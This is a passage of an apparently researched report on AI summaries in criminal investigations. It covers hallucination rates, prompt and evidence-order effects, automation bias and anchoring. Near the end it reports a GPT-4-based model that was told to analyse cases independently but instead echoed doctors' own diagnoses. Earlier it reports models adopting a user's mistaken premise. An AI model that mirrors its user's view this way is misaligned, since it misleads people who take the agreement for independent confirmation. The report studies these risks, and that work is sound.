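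Giving a model the source text reduces factual errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its answers. When o3 had only the question, 34.7 per cent of 681 mentions were wrong or invented. When the researchers also supplied worked examples and the text of the law, 22.8 per cent of 552 were. Recalling legal authorities is harder than repeating what a witness said, so these rates are too high to apply to summaries, and the reduction of about a third is the more useful result.

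Dates and times deserve special attention because ADA invented a time. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 real exchanges between users and 25 models. About 31 per cent of the exchanges contained a hallucination, rising to 60 per cent for questions about dates and times. Most of the errors were mistakes about the world. In 85 exchanges, about 11 per cent of the total, the answer conflicted with what the user had supplied, as happens when a model misreports a file.

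Researchers rarely count omissions, because someone must first decide which facts a summary should contain. Axon's study shows how easily a test can miss them. Kulkarni and colleagues asked 24 experts, chosen for their background in equity and inclusion in law enforcement, to rate 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with the system. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), but completeness scores did not differ significantly (3.83 against 3.73). However, nothing in the paper indicates that the experts had the footage, and without it they could not tell what a report had left out. They also rated finished reports, so the scores do not reflect any errors that officers had already corrected.

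Research on digital evidence is at an early stage. Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model small enough for a force to run on its own computer without sending evidence to a company. They gave it four tasks: judging whether chat messages were relevant to a case, looking for signs of an attack in a log of typed commands, planning an investigation, and using a timeline of computer activity to decide whether someone had stolen data. Across 60 runs, they varied how much reasoning the model wrote out before it answered. The written reasoning gave limited help in checking the answers, and the highest reasoning level did not make the answers better. Because the study used only one prompt for each task, it cannot give a general error rate for phone or computer evidence.

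The newest models are much better than most of those in these studies, and the best evidence on their remaining errors comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from several companies 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original versions of the questions correctly.

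The researchers then measured consistency with 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related versions. A model passed a group only if it answered all four versions correctly on each of four attempts. The same five models passed 85.8 per cent of groups on average. Among all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in the 16 attempts and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately kept questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results would be better on a random set of easy questions.

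None of the questions involved summarising an interview, but the results are still relevant to police tools. A force that tries a tool once on a sample file and gets a good summary has seen only the single-try result. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The visual questions included counting objects, reading text in images and judging where things are relative to one another, all of which a model has to do when it captions CCTV or body-camera footage.

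### How the prompt carries a theory

A language model generates its answer by continuing a text that includes the officer's request, so the wording of the request can steer the answer. In the Gibson case, the officer told Copilot what sentence he wanted. Most steering will be less obvious. "Summarise the evidence that he attacked the brother" assumes the fact in dispute and asks for only one side of the file, even though it sounds neutral. A model could follow that instruction exactly, fabricate nothing, and still return a summary that doesn't mention who swung first.

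*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who use chatbots in place of a lawyer. It argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model bases its answer on the user's mistaken legal premise. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, but there is experimental evidence that text added to a prompt changes how a model assesses a case.

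Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, collected 5,600 responses from GPT-4o to a case in which a firearms examiner testified about a bullet. For half of the responses, the prompt included a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, which had concluded that the scientific basis for matching bullets to guns was inadequate. With the report, GPT-4o judged the firearm evidence more cautiously, whichever wording the examiner used for a match.

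In that experiment the extra text was relevant and made the answers better informed. Other extra text, such as a detective's theory or a list of previous convictions, could plausibly make a model's answers worse, although the researchers did not test this. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Axon's system avoids one such influence by generating the draft without using the incident type or severity that officers enter. When a time is missing, the system also leaves a gap for officers to fill, which is better than inventing one.

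The order of the evidence matters too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. The researchers showed the models the two passages in either order and asked for a rating from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, they also asked for a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials under each set of instructions, and the researchers compared the results with ratings from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

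Both models and people rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating passage came last. The order should not have affected the ratings, because the evidence was identical.

| Who gave the rating | Rise in average guilt rating when incriminating evidence came last | Same, with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

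These are differences between raw averages, and the mix of cases varied slightly between conditions. The order effect remained statistically significant in both models after the researchers adjusted for this. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or the human participants, which suggests newer models may reduce the problem further.

Asking GPT-4o for an interim rating also raised its final rating, whichever order the evidence came in. The final rating rose from 3.54 to 4.24 when the evidence of innocence came last, and from 4.77 to 6.04 when the evidence of guilt came last. Someone who asks a model to rate a suspect as material arrives might therefore get a higher final rating just because they had asked for earlier ones.

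The team tried to remove these biases with three sets of instructions, which told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. Only the instruction to reason carefully significantly reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by about a third of a point. Overall, the instructions had limited and inconsistent effects on the two models. A police force can't assume that telling a tool to be impartial will make it impartial.

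Bessis and colleagues asked for ratings of guilt, which no police tool should produce, and did not test whether document order changes what a summary includes. Their study is still a reason for care with case files, where the order often depends only on when somebody uploaded each document.

### Scores that miss the errors that matter

Suppliers often describe a transcription tool by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Every word counts the same. If a suspect says "I did not hit him" in a 2,000-word interview and the transcript drops only the word "not", the error rate is 0.05 per cent. Dropping a hundred "ums" from the same interview would give a rate of 5 per cent but mislead nobody. A participant at the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe made the same point, that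 the missing 5 per cent could contain a confession. The measure also treats words given to the wrong speaker as ordinary word errors.

Common scores for summaries have a related weakness. BLEU and ROUGE measure how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text that a person has written. If the reference is "The neighbour saw a second man leave by the back gate", a summary that changes "a second man" to "no second man" keeps ten of the eleven words and scores 91 per cent on a simple version of ROUGE. "According to the woman next door, someone else went out through the rear" is roughly correct but scores 18 per cent, because it shares only two words with the reference. BERTScore compares meaning and copes better with changes of wording, but it still measures only similarity to another text, which does not show whether a missing detail was trivial or would have cleared the suspect.

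Two experienced detectives would summarise the same file differently, and either summary could be good, which makes it hard to settle on a reference for judging AI summaries. The workshop participants agreed that human experts should provide the benchmark, while accepting that officers may disagree about what an ideal summary looks like. Researchers increasingly use another language model to mark the summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* gave GPT-4.1 the source, a list of its key facts and the summary, took two independent verdicts, and recorded a hallucination if either verdict reported one. This makes large tests affordable, but Calder and colleagues warn that the marking model has biases.

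A useful test on real case material would check summaries for both errors and missing facts. Assessors would trace each statement in the summary back to the recording or document, to find fabrications, statements attributed to the wrong speaker and doubts that were left out. They would also list the facts in the evidence that the summary should contain, including those that help the suspect, and check which are missing. This list should be written before anyone reads the summary, or the assessors may not notice what is absent. Prosecutors and defence lawyers should help write it, because they know which facts decide a case.

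Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they could do, so that omitting "not" counts far more than omitting "um". They also recommend testing on real police recordings where the law allows, with strong accents, distress, whispering and several people speaking at once, because clean or artificial data can hide important failures. Testers would begin with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting. They should run each file several times, varying the document order and using both neutral and leading prompts, because the experiments on consistency and order show that a single run is not enough.

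Officers' own summaries of the same files need the same marking, because handwritten statements also omit and distort things. An AI error rate of 5 per cent would be an improvement if the human rate were 10 per cent, but not if it were 2.

The test would also have to be far larger than Hertfordshire's. Even if none of its 14 AI statements had contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still have been almost one in five. To be reasonably confident that serious errors affect fewer than one statement in a hundred, testers would need to check about 300 statements without finding any.

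## Do investigators defer to what the machine tells them?

When police use a model to draft a report, the usual safeguard is that an officer reads the draft before signing it. Axon had its drafting system on trial with 326 agencies by early 2025, and Kulkarni and colleagues present human review as part of what makes its reports trustworthy. The safeguard works only if reviewers notice both false statements in the draft and relevant facts that the model left out.

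The most direct evidence on people who work in criminal justice is older than today's language models and concerns fingerprint examiners.

### The print at the top of the list

An examiner can run a fingerprint from a crime scene through an Automated Fingerprint Identification System, which searches a large database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. The examiner then compares the ridges and decides whether any print on the list came from the same finger.

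Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of 15 fingerprints each as part of their normal casework, and moved the matching print up or down the list to test whether the order affected their decisions. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print at the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, add that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first.

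Examiners can reasonably expect the right print near the top of a genuine list, since ranking is meant to put it there. But their conclusions are supposed to rest on the ridges. If the ranking has influenced an examiner's conclusion, a court that hears about both the search and the examiner's match will count them as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the match partly depends on the search.

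### Random scores on faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested a similar idea on face searches, in which software compares an image of an unknown offender with a database of photographs. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as examiners. Each saw a surveillance image of a man and read that he had committed an armed robbery. The image appeared beside photographs of three other men who looked somewhat like him, each with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The participants believed that a program had calculated the scores, but the researchers had assigned them at random.

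Participants rated how similar each man looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then said which of the three, if any, was the robber.

| Score shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how alike the faces looked to participants, by a full point between the highest and lowest scores, but had no detectable effect on whom they named. Another 37 participants said that none of the men was the robber, and two did not answer.

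One explanation for this split is that a machine's score can affect what people see without determining what they decide. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who named the top-scored man runs from about 26 to 44 per cent, so the study could have missed a preference of several percentage points. Another possibility is that the scores were too close together, since 84 out of 100 still sounds like a good match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that stories may sway people more than numbers do, since random biographical details shifted identifications in a companion task. But the two tasks used faces of different races, so comparing them cannot separate that explanation from others.

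Even the effect on ratings may come partly from the order of the faces, because the score of 98 always went with the first one. On the other hand, only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes when the researchers asked them to judge six statements about what they had seen. People who paid closer attention to the scores might have responded more strongly.

In the study, 74 per cent of participants named one of the three men, all of whom were presumably innocent. The study does not show that people pick the suspect with the highest score. An earlier experiment with 376 volunteers, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), found that an algorithm's decision biased people's judgements of whether two faces were alike.

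A face search returns photographs and a score, and the examiner can check the photographs against the original image on the same screen. A language model's summary stands in for evidence the reader may never open. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that confident wording, citations and a tendency to agree with the user lead people to mistake polish for reliability. If they are right, investigators could defer more to a summary than to a score, but experiments on faces and fingerprints cannot show whether this happens.

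### Planted errors in a model's advice

No published experiment appears to have given police officers, lawyers or intelligence analysts a language model's drafts with planted errors and counted how many of the errors they corrected. Studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong rarely use professionals of any kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies, and 20 of them used novices.

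The closest test on professionals involved doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

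The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). About 70 per cent of participants looked at the recommendations, although they didn't have to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

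The 14-point gap is an average over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. But the comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its score. So the trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better with none.

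In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and logged how 77 people, mostly young adults recruited from universities, used them. One of the three tasks was to summarise an article, the closest these experiments come to summarising a case file. The participants who let the fewest errors through read the task carefully at the start and edited the model's text after pasting it. Those who let the most through skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the model's answer.

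Some participants doubted an answer, asked the model a follow-up question and still accepted the misinformation. An officer who asks the chatbot "Are you sure he said that?" may feel that they have checked, although they have not gone back to the interview. The study probably overstates how often this would happen at work, because the researchers told participants to use the model and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. It also shows only that these habits are correlated with missed errors, and careless people may both copy more and check less.

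There are interviews and surveys of lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that American public defenders said misleading summaries were harder to detect than false citations. One described legal research tools that cite a real case for a principle the case does not contain. Looking up the citation would only confirm that the case exists, so the lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

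*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI output by hand. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after they have been caught out. The reverse may also be true, since students who check more will find more fabrications. If the researchers are right, officers whose tool rarely makes an obvious mistake will have little to prompt them to look for subtle ones.

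### What reviewers catch

Reviewers catch many errors when they know to look for them. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a laboratory study of brain activity, 27 people judged 120 items and got 84 per cent right. That figure includes sound items they correctly accepted, so it is not the share of hallucinations they caught. They did slightly worse on false attributes (the properties of a thing) than on false relations between things. The woman "of average height and brown hair" in Hertfordshire's draft was an example of a false attribute.

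*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, a randomised trial, instructors corrected most of the errors in AI summaries of the feedback they gave students, although the researchers examined only a small sample.

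These reviewers had an advantage, because they were correcting accounts of conversations they had taken part in. A patrol officer checking a report of a call they attended has the same advantage. A charging lawyer reading the police summary, or a detective taking over the case from a colleague, has no such memory and can check the draft only by opening the evidence.

Review is less effective at catching omissions, as *For the record* also notes. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured a similar problem in video game testing. Participants looked for defects in images from games, some with help from an AI system. When the system failed to flag a real defect, people using it got 24.6 per cent of those cases right, compared with 34.8 per cent for people working alone. The missing flag seems to have made people less likely to notice the defect.

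Participants who had the system and detailed background information scored 35.7 per cent, about the same as people working alone. In an investigation, the equivalent might be a list of points to prove and known disputes that the officer keeps beside the draft. The size of the effect may not carry over, because spotting a flaw in a game image is much easier to score than noticing that a summary leaves out the second man the neighbour mentioned.

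People may also leave an error uncorrected because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. If an officer can approve a paragraph with one click but has to find the moment in a 90-minute recording before changing it, the software's design favours leaving the paragraph as it is.

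### Time, experience and explanations

Investigators turn to these tools because they are short of time, and time pressure seems to make deference worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates in front of them. In each session, the experts worked under time pressure on half of the images.

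Rosbach and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing an inaccurate estimate from the system. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but the resulting answers were further from the truth. Despite the reversals, the system improved the experts' performance overall. Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results, and some have found that people rely on automation less when time is short.

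Experience gave some protection in that study, as pathologists with more years in the job relied less on the system. But the order of the list still affected fingerprint examiners, who are also experts. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which irrelevant information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced undergraduates. They also point out that experience improves accuracy only when people learn whether their earlier decisions were right. Detectives seldom learn this, and if a false detail in a summary leads to a guilty plea, nobody tells the officer about the mistake.

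Training in AI is different from experience in the job. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still scored lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough to prevent this.

Developers often propose that a tool should explain its answers. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on a system more when it is wrong, but they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. If a model writes three paragraphs on why the former partner probably brought the bottle with him, the detective can test its reasons only by reading the statements the tool was meant to save them from reading. The reasons may just make the claim more persuasive. A note that the woman mentions the bottle 14 minutes into her interview is easier to check, because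 the detective can listen to that part of the recording in seconds.

Experiments on language model text partly support that distinction. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw web search results beside a model's answers were better at detecting hallucinations. They also thought less of the system, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to leave the search results out. *HoT* (2025) found that people checked answers nearly 25 per cent faster when the model highlighted the facts it had used. But earlier research cited in that paper found that poor highlights make people less accurate, so the faster checking is useful only if the highlights are in the right places.

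Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of measures meant to improve how people rely on AI. Seven studies reported that a measure improved reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. A police force therefore can't assume that adding explanations or warnings to a tool will help unless it has tested them on its own staff.

Asking a second AI system may not help either. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks that included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people followed them too readily, including when they were wrong. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Two police tools built on the same model may well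 make the same mistake, and an officer could take their agreement for confirmation.

### When people ignore the machine

Many people do not defer at all. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and reports that in live pilots doctors rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. These doctors chose whether to open a draft and could easily write a short reply themselves. But officers whose force expects them to start from an AI draft have less freedom to ignore it.

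Soldiers may also be better judges of advice than the general public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had earlier done the same experiment. The cadets' instruction in military decision-making and AI may explain the result, but people who choose West Point and volunteer for a survey may also differ from the public in other ways. The task was also a survey exercise, without the pressures of real operations.

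Distrusting a correct system can do harm. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) notes that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

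An investigator could make the same kind of error as the crew. For example, a search tool might flag the neighbour's remark about a second man, and the detective might dismiss it because the tool invented a date the week before. A suspect who should have been cleared may then be charged. Stories about invented football matches and officers who turn into frogs could encourage this error if they teach staff that the output is worthless. Staff need to be able to tell good output from bad, and to find out whether they can, a force has to measure how often its officers were right to overrule a tool as well as how often they overruled it.

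### The errors that get through

Suppose an investigator reviews a draft containing 40 statements, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being unsupported by the evidence. The chance that all 40 are supported is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 55 per cent.

Now suppose the reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors. The chance that any one statement is wrong and gets past the reviewer is 30 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.6 per cent. The chance that a signed draft of 40 statements still contains at least one false statement is then 1 − 0.994⁴⁰, or about 21 per cent.

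The table gives the same result for other error rates and other reviewers. None of these rates has been measured for police drafts.

| Chance that each statement is unsupported | No review | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| 1% | 33% | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

With a 2 per cent error rate, a reviewer would have to catch about 94 per cent of errors to bring the chance that at least one remains below 5 per cent. Review of the speech-recognition notes achieved a smaller improvement than that, even though the reviewers had heard the conversation themselves.

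The calculation assumes that one false statement doesn't make another more likely, and that the reviewer's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on the others. Neither assumption is quite true. The previous section described errors that came in clusters. If errors always came in blocks of four, at the same average rate, the chance of a surviving error would fall from 21 to about 14 per cent, but drafts with a surviving error would often contain several.

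Reviewers are inconsistent too. One who reads closely in the morning and skims at the end of a shift might catch every error in some drafts and none in others. The calculation also does not account for omissions.

The table also shows that a better model may not help a force if officers check its work less carefully. If the error rate halves from 2 to 1 per cent, but officers catch only 40 per cent of errors where they used to catch 70, the chance of a surviving error stays at 21 per cent. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A large enough improvement in the model would outweigh the drop in vigilance. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, unreviewed drafts would contain fewer errors than drafts that started with a 2 per cent error rate and had 70 per cent of their errors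 caught.

Police forces could measure how often their officers catch errors by planting some in drafts, as Axon already does. Officers who know that a draft contains a planted error will probably look harder than usual, and may stop once they find it. A fairer test would put plausible errors into a small share of drafts without telling officers which ones. A draft might wrongly state that someone had a clear view, for example, or leave out an "I think". Before filing a draft, the force would remove any planted errors the officer had missed.

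## Does seeing the AI's account first change the conclusion?

An officer can correct a false statement in an AI summary and still see the case differently than they would have without the summary. Suppose a summary of the woman's interview wrongly states that her former partner arrived with the bottle. The detective plays the recording, hears that she only saw it in his hand, and fixes the line. But the detective was listening for where the bottle came from and barely noticed her remark that another man had been waiting for him by the gate, so that man is still missing from the case.

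The effect of seeing the AI's account first is called anchoring. Unlike automation bias, it affects officers who do check the evidence. They look for evidence relevant to that account and interpret ambiguous evidence in light of it.

Psychologists found such effects long before language models existed. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students played jurors and gave a tentative verdict before a final one. Those who first chose innocent tended to acquit, and those who first chose guilty were more likely to convict. In another experiment, students estimated the chance of a military attack from several reports. An expert's report predicting an attack raised their estimates when it came first.

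Most tools now work AI-first, showing investigators the AI output before they have recorded a view of the evidence. The obvious remedy is to work judgement-first, recording that view before opening the output, but investigators may then anchor on their own view instead. The student jurors seem to have anchored on their earlier verdicts in this way, although some no doubt had good reasons to keep them. Similarly, a detective who writes "former partner, no one else involved" before opening the summary may avoid adopting the summary's theory but find it hard to give up their own.

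### Judging guilt with a machine that is sometimes wrong

The experiments closest to a criminal investigation are in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 150 members of the public in Spain three short cases each, about a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness testimonies that all pointed the same way, five of them clearly. Participants also saw a high or low rating of the defendant's probable guilt, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had made up. The rating agreed with the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

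In each case, everyone gave their own judgement of guilt (high, medium or low) with no AI rating on the screen, and also looked at the AI rating and either confirmed or changed it. Only the order differed, with 74 people judging first and 76 seeing the AI rating first.

| Share of participants who were accurate | Judgement-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
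| Own judgement, in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the wrong AI rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row is the result people usually quote. People who had already seen the wrong rating were much less accurate than people who had not, even though the rating was no longer on the screen when they gave their judgement. The second row shows that when the AI was right, people who had seen its rating were more accurate. The figures in that row look low because participants had to get both cases right. If they did equally well on each, 35.1 per cent corresponds to about 59 per cent per case and 63.2 per cent to about 80.

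The third row matters more than the first for anyone designing a procedure. The first row compares people who had seen the wrong rating with people who had not seen it yet. In practice, an officer who judges first will go on to read the AI output, and the decision made after that is the one that counts. Once the judgement-first group saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent, which means 17 fewer of the 74 people were right. They were still 9 points more accurate than the AI-first group, but chance could easily explain that gap. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from judgement-first being about 6 points worse to its being 25 points better.

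Only 25 of the 150 participants gave the AI's wrong answer, 15 in the AI-first group and 10 in the judgement-first group. Since there were only three possible answers, the other inaccurate participants must have chosen "medium", 35 in the AI-first group and 32 in the judgement-first group. The testimonies clearly supported one end of the scale, the AI's rating was at the other, and nearly half of the participants settled in between. A police force that counted only how often its officers accepted a wrong output would record a success rate of 83 per cent here and miss 67 of the 92 wrong answers.

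Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment to get firmer results, and preregistered it by publishing their plan in advance. They recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave them nine cases with five clear testimonies each. The AI was deliberately wrong in three. This time, participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the testimonies pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18.1 in the judgement-first group and 28.2 in the AI-first group. When the AI was wrong and the testimonies pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 in the judgement-first group and 70.8 in the AI-first group. These gaps are about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

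The advantage of seeing a correct rating first mostly disappeared. Seeing it first moved people 2 points closer to innocence and 3.5 points closer to guilt, and neither difference was significant on its own. Making a judgement first still did little to help people correct wrong ratings. When participants confirmed or changed those ratings, 31.3 per cent of the judgement-first group got all three cases right, compared with 29.5 per cent of the AI-first group.

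These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the AI must be for seeing its output first to help. On average, a wrong rating moved judgements about 9.5 points away from the testimonies, and a correct one moved them about 2.8 points in the right direction. The AI rating therefore improves the average judgement only if it is right in more than about 78 per cent of cases. A good tool may be that accurate. The case for judging before seeing the output would then rest on the minority of cases the tool gets wrong, and on having one opinion in the file that does not depend on it.

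Agudo and colleagues conclude that a person should judge first, the AI should then give a second opinion to catch human errors, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. The last recommendation follows from their results, because participants resolved disagreements badly on their own.

The experiments copied the layout of RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials see the rating and then confirm or change it. According to a press investigation that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the rating 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners rated as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 per cent figure suggests that officials doing routine work may challenge a system less often than volunteers who have just read the evidence, but it covers both correct and wrong ratings, so it does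 not measure how often officials are wrong.

### Professionals who kept their first answers

Experts can make the opposite mistake. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's results alongside each image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the tool's results and could revise their answers.

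The tool marked a finding in red when its confidence reached 0.6. Findings just below and just above that threshold were about equally likely to be real, so the researchers could separate the effect of the marker from the strength of the evidence. Among radiologists who saw the AI results from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 per cent just below the threshold to 48 per cent just above it. Among those who made their own judgement first, it rose from 25 to 40 per cent.

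Recording a view first therefore weakened the anchoring effect, but it also made the radiologists slow to learn from the tool. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the tool disagreed. The tool was more accurate overall than either group, so they missed some correct answers by not changing more. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the judgement-first group did slightly better when the tool was wrong (66 per cent accurate against 62) and slightly worse when it was right (94 against 96). Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 90 and 91 per cent.

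Expertise is probably part of the reason the radiologists kept their first answers when the Spanish volunteers gave theirs up, but confidence may matter too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved reasoning puzzles, recorded an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw an AI answer. When the two answers conflicted, they switched to the AI's 81.8 per cent of the time if they had been least confident, and 35.9 per cent if they had been most confident. This analysis was exploratory, and it included cases in which switching was the right choice. It still suggests that recording a judgement first protects people only when they are confident in it, and a new detective with a confusing file may not be.

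The software may explain some of the difference too. In Agudo and colleagues' final step, the screen showed the AI's rating and asked participants to confirm or change it, so anyone who wanted to keep their own answer had to enter it again. The radiologists' answers stayed in the form unless they changed them. Nobody has tested whether this matters, but it would be simple to test, and police software could easily use either design. Linear sequential unmasking goes further by limiting how much an examiner may revise a recorded judgement.

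Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step of making a judgement first to slow radiologists down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The radiologists who judged first rated the tool useful for 17 per cent of images, against 36 per cent in the other group. The sample is small, so this gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it is a practical problem, because staff who find the tool useless after making their own judgement will want to skip one of the two steps.

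### A second opinion that repeats the first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders using a language model. Seventy American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases taken from real patients, with help from a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82 per cent. The 3-point difference was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, and that difference was significant.

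This is the best result for showing professionals the AI's answer first, fairly clearly because anchoring on the model usually meant anchoring on a good answer. The model working alone scored close to 90 per cent, well above the 75 per cent scored by doctors using ordinary references, and the researchers planted no errors.

The judgement-first doctors in the trial pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its answers suggest that it did not. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of judgement-first cases. When the model had seen only the patient's details, its list included all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases. A detective could easily create the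 same problem by writing down a theory and then asking a chatbot to review the file in the same conversation. The chatbot may repeat the theory, and the detective may take that for independent support. The recorded judgement therefore has to be kept where the model cannot read it.

### Where the summary goes on the screen

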